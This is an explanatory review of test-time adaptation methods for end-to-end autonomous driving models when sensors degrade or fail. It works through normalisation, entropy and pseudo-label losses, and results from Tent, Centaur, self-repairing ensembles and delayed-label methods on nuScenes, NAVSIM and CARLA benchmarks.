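# Test-time adaptation for autonomous driving under sensor failure

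## Sensor failure and adaptation without labels

Test-time adaptation (TTA) methods change a machine-learning model after deployment, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. In autonomous driving, TTA is usually meant to handle distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. Fog, a new city or a failing sensor can cause such a shift. Engineers train a driving network on recordings in which the sensors mostly worked and other cars, pedestrians and lanes are labelled. On the road there are no labels, and when a camera lens gets dirty, the car has to rely on the degraded images.

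In a 2026 talk at Y Combinator's Startup School, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, showed an example of a car with a blocked camera. According to Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026), the car caught a tree branch that its wipers couldn't shake off and drove itself back to the depot using its other sensors. TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, which draws on Electrek's report, says the branch was caught in the wipers and covered the camera lens. Neither article reports how much of the view was blocked. They also don't mention any change to the model's weights during the drive back, so the car probably coped with the blocked camera without adapting its model.

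### From sensors to a planned path

Waymo's cars carry three main kinds of sensor. Cameras supply high resolution and colour, but they are passive, and darkness and glare degrade them, as Dolgov said in a talk excerpted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026). Lidar fires laser pulses and measures their reflections, which gives the 3D shape of the surroundings directly. Radar has much lower resolution, but it works through fog, rain and snow, and it measures speed from the Doppler shift.

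In a March 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Dolgov said that each kind of sensor has its own encoder, a part of the network that turns raw readings into features, which are long lists of numbers that later layers can use. The system combines all the features into one joint estimate of the scene, and a decoder turns that estimate into driving. He said the system does not form three separate pictures and compare them, or switch from one sensor to another when the weather worsens. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the same component as an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar inputs over time and passes on both recognised objects and learned features.

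Research models often represent the joint estimate as a bird's-eye view, a flat grid of the ground around the car in which each cell holds a list of features for that patch of road. Lidar points are easy to place in the grid because each one already has a position in space. A camera pixel gives a direction but no distance, so the network either estimates a depth for each pixel and places its features at that depth, or projects each grid cell into the camera images and collects the features it lands on. The model merges the sensors' grids and usually adds the grid from a moment ago, shifted by the distance the car has moved since. The planning layers use the combined grid to output a path, a list of positions for the next few seconds.

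An end-to-end driving model is a network trained as a whole to do all this. UniAD, a widely used research model of this kind, works from camera images and the car's own motion readings. Training everything together lets the planner use details that a hand-built interface would discard. It also means that bad camera features enter the shared grid from which the network computes the path.

### Kinds of sensor failure

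*Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift in models with several input types, though it is not about cars specifically. A reliability shift means a degraded sensor, which still delivers data, but of a quality lowered by noise, blur or interference. Examples are dirt on a lens, motion blur and a lidar that has lost half its beams. An availability shift means a missing sensor, which delivers no data because the device has failed, as with a dead camera, or because the connection has dropped.

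Degraded and missing sensors need different remedies. With a degraded sensor, the network can still run as designed, but its features are inaccurate. With a missing sensor, as Li and colleagues point out, the model cannot compute the fused features in the normal way, and something has to replace the absent part. A missing sensor is also easier to detect, because software can quite easily check whether packets have stopped arriving, while a degraded camera keeps sending images of the right size at the right rate.

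The branch case falls between degraded and missing. The camera was presumably still sending frames, so by the definition it was degraded, but it was effectively missing for the part of the road behind the branch. Weather similarly complicates the distinction across sensors. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that in dense fog cameras degrade, lidar may do better or worse than cameras depending on droplet size, and radar is hardly affected.

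The car's estimate of its location or heading can be wrong even when every image is perfect. A heading error of 2 degrees shifts the estimated position of an object 50 metres ahead by about 1.7 metres to the side, roughly half a lane. If the model uses the car's measured movement (its ego motion) to line up the old grid with the new one, errors in that measurement can smear a parked van across two places.

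Errors in position and heading data can greatly degrade planning. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added random position and heading errors to UniAD's inputs, together with motion blur. At the mildest of their five levels, with typical errors of 0.2 metres and half a degree, the planned path missed the recorded one by 1.62 metres on average, against 0.94 metres on clean inputs. The heaviest image noise they used, with correct position data, raised the average error to only 1.38 metres. This comparison is rough because an unknown share of the 1.62 metres comes from the blur.

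### Why a trained network fails

Part of the explanation lies in the normalisation layers, which sit throughout a deep network and rescale the internal signals so that later layers receive values in a familiar range. For a signal $x$ the layer computes

$$y = \gamma \cdot \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns in training. In the most common older type, batch normalisation, the layer uses a mean and variance stored from the training data. Those stored numbers describe clean sensors.

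A hypothetical signal that responds to lane paint has a value of 6 on paint and 2 on bare tarmac in clear weather, and the normalization layer has stored a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the layer outputs +1 for paint and −1 for tarmac. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so only the paint signal gets through. If fog weakens the signal to 1.5 on paint and 0.5 on tarmac, the same layer outputs −1.25 and −1.75. Both become zero, so later layers can't distinguish paint from tarmac, although the two still differed in the layer's input.

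Recomputing the mean and variance from the foggy data (a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5) restores +1 and −1. Keeping the stored mean and variance but changing the scale to 4 and the shift to 6 gives the same result. TTA often adjusts only scales and shifts because there are few of them and, in a case like this, they are enough.

Many recent driving models instead use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance from the current input and so has no stored statistics to become outdated. If fog weakened every feature in the same proportion, the layer would cancel the effect. But real corruption changes some features much more than others, and normalisation doesn't correct these uneven changes. The layer then applies scales and shifts that training fitted to clean data. The failure is therefore less clear-cut than in the lane-paint example, and the argument for adjusting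 $\gamma$ and $\beta$ is somewhat weaker, or at least less direct.

Rescaling cannot recover information that never reached the sensor. If an opaque branch makes paint and tarmac both read 0, they get the same output under any scale and shift. The car then needs another source of information, though adaptation can still help when a signal has shifted rather than disappeared.

### Changing the weights on the road

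Fang and colleagues write down the update rule that TTA methods share. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(x;\, \theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights that the method may change, typically the scales and shifts, and $x$ is the latest input. $L$ is the loss, a number that training reduces. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the direction in which the loss grows fastest, so the method moves the weights in the opposite direction, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far. If a scale is 1.000, its gradient is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01, the new scale is 0.995. In continual adaptation, the method starts each frame with the weights left by the previous update.

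This is ordinary gradient descent, the method that first trained the network, except that $L$ contains no label. The car has to compute $L$ itself, for example from how unsure the model's outputs are (entropy minimisation makes them more confident) or how far they are from a pseudo-label, one of the model's own outputs used as the target. Nearly all the disagreement about TTA in driving is about what $L$ should be, and whether any available choice is good enough for updating the weights of a car's model.

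Fang and colleagues update only about 30,000 of UniAD's 132 million parameters. Their abstract gives the average share over six models as 0.11%, but the counts in their table give an average of about 0.011%, so the abstract seems to report a per-mille figure as a percentage.

Retraining is the established alternative to test-time adaptation (TTA). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a cycle in which the company extracts relevant data from the fleet, labels them automatically, retrains the models, and checks the result in simulation and then against its safety framework. Data from a camera obstruction can enter that cycle and improve a later release, but they don't help the car whose camera is blocked now. TTA could in principle help that car, but it would start using the new weights within a frame or so of creating them, before anyone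 had validated them.

Domain adaptation, an older research field, also needs no labels for the new conditions. It trains on labelled data from the familiar setting (clear days, say) together with unlabelled data from the new one (foggy days), and pushes the network to produce similar features for both. This requires data from the new setting before deployment. A company can film fog in advance, but nobody has a collection of every branch, crack and splash of mud. Test-time training, the older name for updating weights on test inputs with a self-supervised loss, overlaps heavily with TTA. Some versions include the loss in the original training, so they can't be used on a model that somebody else has already trained.

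### Test beds and measures

Researchers mostly test these methods on public benchmarks with artificial corruption. Each type of corruption is commonly graded from severity 1 to 5, a scale that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced for image classifiers in 2019. The levels are not comparable between types, because the same level can do different amounts of harm. On UniAD, Fang and colleagues found that severity-5 fog raised the average path error from 0.94 to 1.03 metres, while severity-5 Gaussian noise, a random speckle over the whole image, raised it to 1.38.

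nuScenes is a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, in scenes of about 20 seconds. Testing on it is open loop: the model plans a path at each frame, but the recording carries on as it did on the day, whatever the plan. The usual measures are L2 error, the distance in metres between the planned path and the path the car actually drove, and the collision rate, the percentage of plans that would have hit something in the recording. Fang and colleagues average both over horizons of 1, 2 and 3 seconds. They let the weights change from frame to frame within a scene and reset them at the start of the next.

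NAVSIM goes a step further. A simulated car follows the planned path for a few seconds, though the other traffic keeps to its recorded movements and does not react. The benchmark's score, PDMS, runs from 0 to 100 and combines five parts, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{PDMS} = 100 \times NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $EP$ for progress, $TTC$ for keeping enough time to collision, and $C$ for comfort. A plan with progress of 0.8 and full marks on the other terms scores about 92. If the car leaves the drivable area, $DAC$ is 0 and so is the whole score. Fang and colleagues take a single adaptation step for each NAVSIM sample, using three observations, and then restore the original weights, so their NAVSIM results don't show how the method performs over long runs of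 updates.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark. The model drives a car in the CARLA simulator, where its steering and braking determine what the cameras show next, and the other traffic responds. The benchmark measures the share of routes that the model completes successfully and gives a driving score that deducts for infractions. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car.

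To compare results across models, researchers often report a recovery rate, the share of the lost performance that adaptation wins back:

$$RR = \frac{M_{\text{corrupted}} - M_{\text{adapted}}}{M_{\text{corrupted}} - M_{\text{clean}}} \times 100\%$$

Suppose a model's L2 error is 1.0 metre on clean inputs, 2.0 metres with a dirty camera, and 1.7 metres with the same dirty camera after adaptation. The dirt adds 1.0 metre of error and adaptation removes 0.3 metres of it, so the recovery rate is 30%. The error is still 0.7 metres higher than with a clean camera. If adaptation instead raised the error to 2.1 metres, the rate would be −10%. The formula also works for PDMS, where higher is better, because both differences change sign.

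Recovery rates are best read alongside the raw errors in metres, because the denominator is the error that corruption added. When that is small, a trivial improvement gives a large percentage. Under severity-5 noise, Fang and colleagues report a mean L2 recovery of 36.4% over six models. One of the six, CoIRL-AD, recovered 94.8%, but the noise had raised its error by only about two centimetres, from 0.63 to 0.65 metres. The mean of the other five is 24.7%.

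### Four views of what to learn from

Some researchers think the model's own most likely outputs are good enough training targets, since many of them stay correct when a sensor degrades, and making the model more confident in them tends to bring its internal signals back into a usable range. Others prefer to have the model predict where the car will be and train it on the difference between that prediction and the car's measured position, a signal that does not depend on the model's confidence. A third group uses the outputs of the sensors that still work as targets for correcting the one that has failed. Sceptics would keep the deployed weights fixed and rely on robust training beforehand, redundant sensors and a safe way to stop or get home.

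## The case for learning from the model's own most likely outputs

A driving model keeps computing outputs when a camera lens gets dirty, and those outputs are the easiest training signal for the car to obtain. They don't require a second sensor that covers the same stretch of road, so a car with only cameras could use them. They are also available as soon as the network has processed the frame, whereas a method that compares a predicted position with the measured one has to wait until the car gets there.

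Whether the outputs are good enough to learn from depends on how the corruption changes them. Suppose a planner gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three manoeuvres on a clean image, and noise halves all three. As probabilities, the clean scores are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the noisy ones are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The noisy probabilities are closer together, but the same manoeuvre still ranks first. Training the model towards that manoeuvre widens the gaps between the scores again, without needing a label for the correct manoeuvre.

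Raising the probability of an output that already ranks first does not change the planner's choice of manoeuvre, but it can affect other parts of a driving network that use the probabilities as well as the ranking. If the probability of a pedestrian falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a later stage that ignores everything below 0.7 will drop the pedestrian. More importantly, all the outputs share the scales and shifts that TTA usually changes, so an update that sharpens the easy answers in a frame also alters the features behind the hard ones, where the right answer may have slipped to second place. Learning from top-ranked outputs can therefore work even when some are wrong, as long as most are right and the same distortion affects the wrong ones; otherwise, the update reinforces the errors.

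### Two losses and their gradients

The last layer of a classifier produces a score $z_k$ for each possible output $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_k} = p_j\,(\mathbb{1}[j=k] - p_k)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=k]$ is 1 if $j$ and $k$ are the same output and 0 otherwise.

The pseudo-label loss takes the top-ranked output $c$ as if it were the true label and applies cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. Holding $c$ fixed and using the derivative above gives

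$$L_{\text{PL}} = -\log p_c, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{PL}}}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{1}{p_c}\,p_c\,(\mathbb{1}[k=c] - p_k) = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=c]$$

This gradient is the vector of probabilities minus a one-hot target, which has a 1 for the chosen output $c$ and 0 everywhere else. Supervised training would produce the same gradient if a person had labelled the frame with $c$.

Entropy minimisation names no winner. Its loss is the Shannon entropy of the probabilities, which is zero when one output has all the probability and largest when all outputs are equally likely:

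$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_j (\log p_j + 1)\,p_j\,(\mathbb{1}[j=k] - p_k) = -p_k(\log p_k + 1) + p_k(1 - H) = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

For three outputs with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 (with natural logarithms), and the two losses give these gradients:

| Probability | Pseudo-label gradient | Entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.40 | −0.23 |
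| 0.3 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| 0.1 | +0.10 | +0.14 |

Under both losses, an update raises the first score and lowers the other two. The pseudo-label loss lowers the runner-up's score the most, while entropy in this case most lowers the score of the least likely output.

The losses differ more when the model is unsure. The entropy loss raises every output whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, so with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 it raises the first two and lowers the third. When the probabilities are all equal, its gradient is zero. The pseudo-label loss raises only the top output, even when its lead is small, and pushes harder the smaller the lead is. With only two outputs, a top output at 0.55 gets a push of 0.45 from the pseudo-label loss and 0.05 from the entropy loss. The entropy push peaks at 0.22, when the top output has a probability of about 0.82. If confident outputs are more often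 right, the entropy loss therefore puts more of its push on predictions that are likely to be correct. Methods that use pseudo-labels usually add a confidence threshold, which has a similar effect because it excludes uncertain predictions.

Neither loss can change which output ranks first if it acts directly on the scores of a single input, because the top output always gets the largest increase. The losses can correct a decision only by changing weights that many outputs share. Both are still widely used. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts them as two of five families of feedback for learning at test time. The other three are consistency between altered copies of an input, reconstruction of the input, and feedback from outside the model.

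### Tent

Researchers had long used entropy as an extra loss when training with few labels. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) was the first to use it as the only loss for adapting a trained model to shifted test data. For each batch of test images, Tent replaces the means and variances that the batch-normalisation layers stored in training with the batch's own. It then takes one gradient step on those layers' scales and shifts to reduce the entropy of the predictions. The model makes its predictions for a batch before this step, so the step helps only from the next batch on.

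When adapting to a single image, the model can reach zero entropy by putting all its probability on whatever it already ranks first. Wang and colleagues made this harder by optimising a batch of predictions together over a small set of shared parameters, the scales and shifts. When they let all the parameters change instead, the model never did better than without adaptation.

The main small-scale test used CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs in 100 categories with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. At the highest severity, the unadapted network misclassified 67.2% of the images. Recomputing the normalisation statistics cut the error to 42.6%, adding pseudo-labels brought it to 41.2%, and Tent reached 37.3%. About four fifths of Tent's improvement thus came from recomputing the statistics, which doesn't involve a loss. A driving model with layer normalisation can't get that part of the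 improvement, because it has no stored statistics to replace.

The example of lane paint in fog shows why the statistics matter so much. The step that set both foggy signals to zero also blocks the gradient, so neither loss could have restored them until the layer recomputed its mean and variance.

Tent's batches contained 64 or 128 shuffled images, whereas a car receives consecutive frames of much the same street. But minimizing entropy can work on a single frame if the frame contains enough separate predictions. Wang and colleagues also tried Tent on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, trained on pictures from a video game and tested on photographs from real cities. The overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 28.8% to 35.8%, and it reached 36.4% when they adapted to one photograph at a time, with ten steps for each.

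Tent can also do harm. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. This is roughly what one would expect from the argument for the method, since most of the network's top-ranked answers were wrong. Error on CIFAR-100-C started nearly as high, but there the recomputed statistics had made most answers right before the entropy loss had much effect. Tent didn't help on two test sets with natural shifts, which other researchers had made by collecting new photographs in the same way as the old ones. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, cites a finding from EATA, one of Tent's successors, that adapting on the inputs the model is least certain about (those with high entropy) can hurt performance.

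The most direct result for a driving model with a corrupted camera comes from Fang and colleagues, who ran UniAD under severity-5 Gaussian noise with the entropy of the perception outputs as the only loss. The average path error fell from 1.38 to 1.33 metres, a recovery rate of 11.4%, and the collision rate fell from 0.95% to 0.92%, a recovery rate of 4.5%. The path error improved most in the near future, falling from 0.60 to 0.52 metres at 1 second ahead but only from 2.25 to 2.22 metres at 3 seconds. Collisions over the 2-second horizon rose from 0.83% to 0.91%. Entropy alone helped a little, though it acted directly on perception and only indirectly on the planned path.

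### Self-training of driving policies

Driving researchers first used a planner's own outputs as labels offline, before anyone tried it on a moving car. In *SelfD*, Zhang, Zhu and Ohn-Bar (2022) trained a camera-based planner on labelled recordings from Boston and used it to label 10 hours of YouTube driving videos. They then trained a new copy of the planner on those pseudo-labels and trained it again on the Boston labels.

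Zhang and colleagues tested the result on recordings from Singapore. Before self-training, the planned positions were on average 1.14 metres from the driven ones. Plain self-training increased this error slightly, to 1.18 metres. The error fell to 1.00 metre only when they added "what if" labels. For each video frame, they fed the planner many speeds and commands (turn left, go straight, turn right) and used each resulting path as a separate training example. This let the planner learn from situations that the driver in the video had never been in.

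The last round of training, on true labels from Boston, also mattered. After training on the pseudo-labels alone, even with the "what if" examples, the error was 1.19 metres, still worse than the original planner's. The last round brought the error below the original planner's, but a car adapting on the road has no true labels to train on.

In CARLA, the simulator behind Bench2Drive, the same procedure raised the share of completed routes from 12% to 25%. Collisions per 10 kilometres stayed about the same, at 11.3 before and 11.5 after. When Zhang and colleagues added unlabelled images from the test town, the collision rate fell to 5.2. The last result is more encouraging for TTA, because TTA also learns from unlabelled images of the place where the car is driving.

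In 2024, Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive*, extended self-training to a continuous stream of about 10 million YouTube video frames, each of which the model processed only once. Five networks estimated how the camera had moved between successive frames, and the average of their estimates gave the path the driver had taken, which served as the training label. Where the estimates differed widely, the system smoothed the label using neighbouring frames. After the whole stream, the planner's average error was 1.13 metres, against 1.18 for the best of three rival methods. Lai and colleagues avoided labels sampled from the planner partly because they can be very noisy. Their labels need later frames, so the method is closer to learning from the car's measured movement than to learning from the model's top-ranked outputs.

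### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) applied entropy minimisation to the plan itself, during driving rather than offline. They call this test-time training, although their main version adds nothing to the original training. Centaur builds on Hydra-MDP, a planner that uses cameras and lidar and chooses from a fixed list of 8,192 possible 4-second paths. The last part of the network, the score decoder, predicts how well each path would do on the five components of PDMS. The planner combines these predictions into one score per path and picks the path with the highest score. Planning therefore resembles classification with 8,192 classes, which makes it possible to compute an entropy.

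Entropy over the whole list of paths would be a misleading measure of doubt. Suppose the road is straight and 1,000 nearly identical straight paths share the probability equally. The entropy is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, although there's no real doubt about where to go. If the model instead splits its probability evenly between one path to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, the entropy is only $\ln 2$, or about 0.7, although this doubt is dangerous. Minimising entropy over the whole list would penalise a direction just because the list contains many versions of it, and would penalise driving straight the most.

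Centaur therefore measures uncertainty about direction. It first draws 100 candidates from the list at random, favoring paths with higher average scores. Five of these candidates serve as anchors. The two with the largest sideways offsets represent sharp left and sharp right, the two with about half those offsets represent slight left and slight right, and the one with the smallest offset represents forward. Each remaining candidate joins the cluster of its closest anchor. Centaur then divides the sum of the predicted scores in each cluster by the total across all five. The cluster entropy is the entropy of the five resulting shares.

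Here is a hypothetical set of 100 candidates:

| Direction | Paths | Mean score | Summed score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp left | 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Slight left | 30 | 0.6 | 18 | 0.36 |
| Forward | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Slight right | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Sharp right | 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.04 |

The cluster entropy is

$$H = -(2 \times 0.04 \ln 0.04 + 0.36 \ln 0.36 + 0.40 \ln 0.40 + 0.16 \ln 0.16) \approx 1.29$$

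which is fairly close to the maximum for five directions, $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. If the forward share rose to 0.68 and the others fell to 0.02, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.02, the entropy would drop to 0.96.

The shares are computed by dividing sums, not with a softmax, so the gradient differs slightly from the one above. For a path in cluster $a$ with share $s_a$, and a total score of $T$ over all candidates, it is $-(\ln s_a + H)/T$, which is the same for every path in the cluster. In the example, scores rise in clusters with a share above $e^{-1.29}$, or about 0.28, so forward and slight left go up and the rest go down. The first update mostly reduces the shares of the unlikely directions and does little to separate the two leading ones.

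In the example, slight left has better paths on average, but forward gets a stronger push because it has more candidates. Summing the scores therefore brings back a little of the problem with near-identical paths, though the limit of 100 candidates keeps it small.

Centaur can change the planner's decision, which a plain pseudo-label on the top path could not do. Sima and colleagues show a roundabout where Hydra-MDP picked a slight left turn into oncoming traffic. That path had the highest score, but the other paths in its cluster scored poorly. After adaptation, the planner went slightly right instead. Centaur in effect trains the model toward its most likely direction, which isn't always the direction of its top-ranked path. In another scene, the update raised the scores of two better paths, but not enough to outrank a confident first choice.

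The weight update is small. For each frame, Centaur computes and stores the gradient of the cluster entropy. Before planning, it averages the gradients of the last four frames and takes a single step on the score decoder, with a step size of 0.0001, leaving the perception layers unchanged. Because the step uses only past frames, a second processor could compute the gradients while the planner runs. Sima and colleagues didn't do this in their timing tests, where a close variant of Centaur took 312.5 milliseconds per frame and the unadapted planner took 243.9. *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) uses the entropy of the path scores only to set how many candidates the planner keeps, and doesn't change the weights.

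In local tests on NAVSIM, adaptation raised PDMS from 90.3 to 92.6, roughly halving the gap to the recorded human drivers, who scored 94.8. The time-to-collision score improved most, from 93.9 to 98.0, while progress fell slightly, from 86.5 to 85.9. Other measures of uncertainty also helped. PDMS reached 91.8 with entropy over the 100 candidates without clusters, and also with "semantic entropy", which groups paths by their predicted scores instead of their direction. Sima and colleagues argue convincingly against using entropy over all 8,192 paths, but they didn't test it.

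It is less certain that clustering by direction helps than that adapting does. Sima and colleagues trained each version three times for the official NAVSIM leaderboard, where Centaur scored 92.10 ± 0.33 and the semantic-entropy variant scored 91.87 ± 0.19. These scores are too close to separate with three runs each. The leaderboard's only entry for Hydra-MDP without adaptation is an ensemble of three models, which scored 91.26, so the full gain of 2.3 points over a single model comes from the local tests.

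Test labels may also have leaked into the method. In the main text, Sima and colleagues write that the odds of drawing a candidate depend on its average expert score on the test set. Computing an expert score requires the true positions of the other traffic, which a car wouldn't have. In the supplement, they say the averages come from the training set. The supplement is more detailed and probably right, in which case the odds use no test labels, only general knowledge about which paths tend to be good. If the main text is right, the leak is still mild. An average over thousands of frames can't reveal the best path for any one of them, but it could bias the candidates towards paths that suit this test set. The comparison with unadapted Hydra-MDP would then be somewhat unfair, but the comparison between measures of doubt would hardly change, since the main alternatives use the same candidates.

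*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) offers some outside evidence. It lists Centaur at 90.0 PDMS on a weaker version of Hydra-MDP that scores 87.0 by itself. The method it proposes fine-tunes small add-on modules on difficult cases, and a check of the model's uncertainty decides during driving when to use them. Without that check the planner scored 89.7, and adding test-time training brought it to 91.3. With the check and no test-time training it scored 91.6. So a planner with fixed weights got at least as much out of knowing when it was unsure. (The paper's formula maximises entropy where Centaur minimises it, which is presumably a slip.)

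Sima and colleagues also built navsafe, a set of 229 difficult frames from the NAVSIM test data in ten categories. In bad weather, PDMS rose from 35.7 for Hydra-MDP to 60.2 for Centaur, and at roundabouts it rose from 32.6 to 76.5. When the car had to yield, for example to pedestrians, PDMS fell from 71.6 to 59.3. That category has only 11 scenes, so the whole drop could come from a little more than one scene going from full marks to zero. The roundabout result is no more reliable, since it comes from 7 scenes.

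The bad-weather result looks more reliable because it covers 39 scenes, but the way the scenes were found probably inflates it. To find difficult frames, Sima and colleagues sorted the test clips by how well Hydra-MDP did on them. The resulting set may contain an unusual number of frames on which Hydra-MDP happened to do badly, in which case almost any change to the model would look like an improvement. LTF, a simpler camera-only planner, scored 62.8 on the same frames without adaptation, higher than Centaur's score.

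These scenes are hard, but the cameras and lidar were working, even in the rain. Centaur also doesn't update the perception layers, which a degraded camera affects first. The results show that reducing uncertainty can improve the choice between paths when the inputs are normal. Sima and colleagues don't show or claim that the score decoder can compensate for bad features.

### Learning from a consensus

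A model that learns from its own output cannot detect that a sensor is giving it bad data. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) address this by using several networks that receive different inputs. The networks control simulated walking robots rather than cars, mainly a four-legged robot called the ant, and the sensors measure quantities such as joint angles.

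Before deployment, the researchers hide a random part of the sensor readings from each network in the ensemble, and each learns to walk with what it has. If one sensor later fails, only the networks that use it go wrong. Every network outputs a proposed action $\mu_n$ and a variance $\sigma_n^2$, which says how unsure it is. A procedure borrowed from the Kalman filter, a standard tool for combining noisy measurements, merges the proposals into a consensus with mean $\bar{\mu}$ and variance $\bar{\sigma}^2$. Networks with low variance count for more. The consensus controls the robot, and it also serves as the pseudo-label for every network:

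$$L = -\sum_n (1 - k_n^2)\,\log p(\bar{\mu} \mid \mu_n, \sigma_n^2), \qquad k_n = \frac{\bar{\sigma}^2}{\bar{\sigma}^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

The factor $1 - k_n^2$ gives more weight to uncertain networks. If the consensus has a variance of 0.04, a network with the same variance gets a weight of 0.75, and one with a variance of 0.36 gets 0.99. But the logarithm has the opposite effect, because its pull on $\mu_n$ is the distance to the consensus divided by $\sigma_n^2$. Overall, the more uncertain network has to be about seven times as far from the consensus to get the same pull. The correction therefore relies on uncertain networks also being far from the consensus. The system makes this update after every time step, using an approximate gradient that doesn't require it to store and replay the past.

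Lemmel and colleagues tested three kinds of sensor failure. In the first, they added a constant error of 0.1 to one of the ant's leg joint readings, and the robot could no longer walk. Ensembles whose networks each received 50% or 70% of the readings recovered to nearly their original performance over 100 episodes of adaptation, in three runs each. An ensemble whose networks all received every reading did not recover, nor did any ensemble without updates. In the second test, they set another joint's reading to zero to imitate a missing sensor, and the 50% ensemble recovered partly. In the third, they slowly increased the noise on two readings of a different robot, the half-cheetah, up to a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot got further before collapsing with updates than without them. The paper presents all three results as graphs, without a table of recovery figures.

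This is better evidence on sensor failure than anything from Centaur, because the sensors actually failed. The comparison with the full-view ensemble also suggests why the method works. The networks in that ensemble had the same inputs and all went wrong together, and their consensus was no better as a training target than a single network's output would have been. The useful information came from the networks that didn't depend on the faulty sensor, so the method resembles those that use a working sensor to supervise learning for a failed one.

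This method would be harder to apply to cars. Engineers can hide a walking robot's leg angles one at a time, and the other joints reveal a good deal about the hidden one. A car's front camera, however, may be the only sensor that can read a traffic light. The ant also recovered slowly. It stopped walking altogether and regained the ability over many episodes, starting afresh each time. A car can't practise like that in traffic, so an ensemble of driving networks would have to correct itself while its consensus was still good enough to drive on.

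## The case for learning from what happens next

Later observations can directly correct a model's confident mistakes, which entropy minimisation and pseudo-labels can't do because they push the model towards outputs it already rates most likely. If the model predicts that a cyclist will be 12 metres ahead in half a second, and the cyclist is then 10 metres ahead, the prediction was 2 metres out however confident the model was. The car has to wait for this error signal, but nobody has to label the data.

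A car can check its predictions about other road users by comparing their predicted positions with where it later detects them. It can also check its predictions about itself by comparing its planned position with its current one. The two checks have different weaknesses when a sensor fails.

### Delayed labels in trajectory prediction

Researchers already used delayed labels in trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting where other road users will go. In *T4P*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2024) trained a forecasting model on one driving dataset and let it continue learning on another. The model proposes six possible paths for each road user over the next 3 seconds. Three seconds later the real path is known, and the model takes a training step on the difference. Over three such dataset changes, the average error of the best of the six paths fell from 0.96 to 0.42 metres.

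Even with true labels, the error depended on which layers were trained. On 6-second forecasts, it was 1.11 metres without adaptation. Training only the last part of the network on the delayed labels reduced it to 0.86 metres, while training every layer on them reduced it to 0.94. Park and colleagues got the best result, 0.78 metres, by training every layer with a second loss that taught the model to fill in hidden pieces of paths and lanes. They also tried updating only the normalisation layers, the usual choice in TTA for driving, but on 3-second forecasts the error was 1.02 metres, slightly worse than without adaptation. The network takes paths and lane maps as input, not images, so this last result may not apply to a noisy camera, where normalisation updates have more error to correct.

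Waiting longer can also help. An older method in the same comparison, which updates only the last layer, had an error of 0.69 metres when it waited for the full 3 seconds of the true path and 0.91 metres when it waited for half that time.

The labels in these experiments were the datasets' own tracks, which are much cleaner than what a car with a dirty lens would record. Da Silva Martins (2026) discusses this gap between benchmark annotations and real perception outputs in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, and gives the forecasting model an estimate of how uncertain each tracked position is.

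### EvoPSF

In *EvoPSF*, Jin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used the delayed labels from the car's own detector to improve planning. They argue that bad plans mostly come from bad forecasts of what other road users will do. They started from SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that represents the scene as a list of objects instead of a full bird's-eye grid.

SparseDrive outputs several candidate paths with scores. EvoPSF turns the scores into probabilities, computes their entropy, and updates the model only if the entropy is at least 1.7779. Six equally likely paths would have an entropy of $\ln 6 \approx 1.792$, so if there are six candidates, an update happens only when their probabilities are nearly equal.

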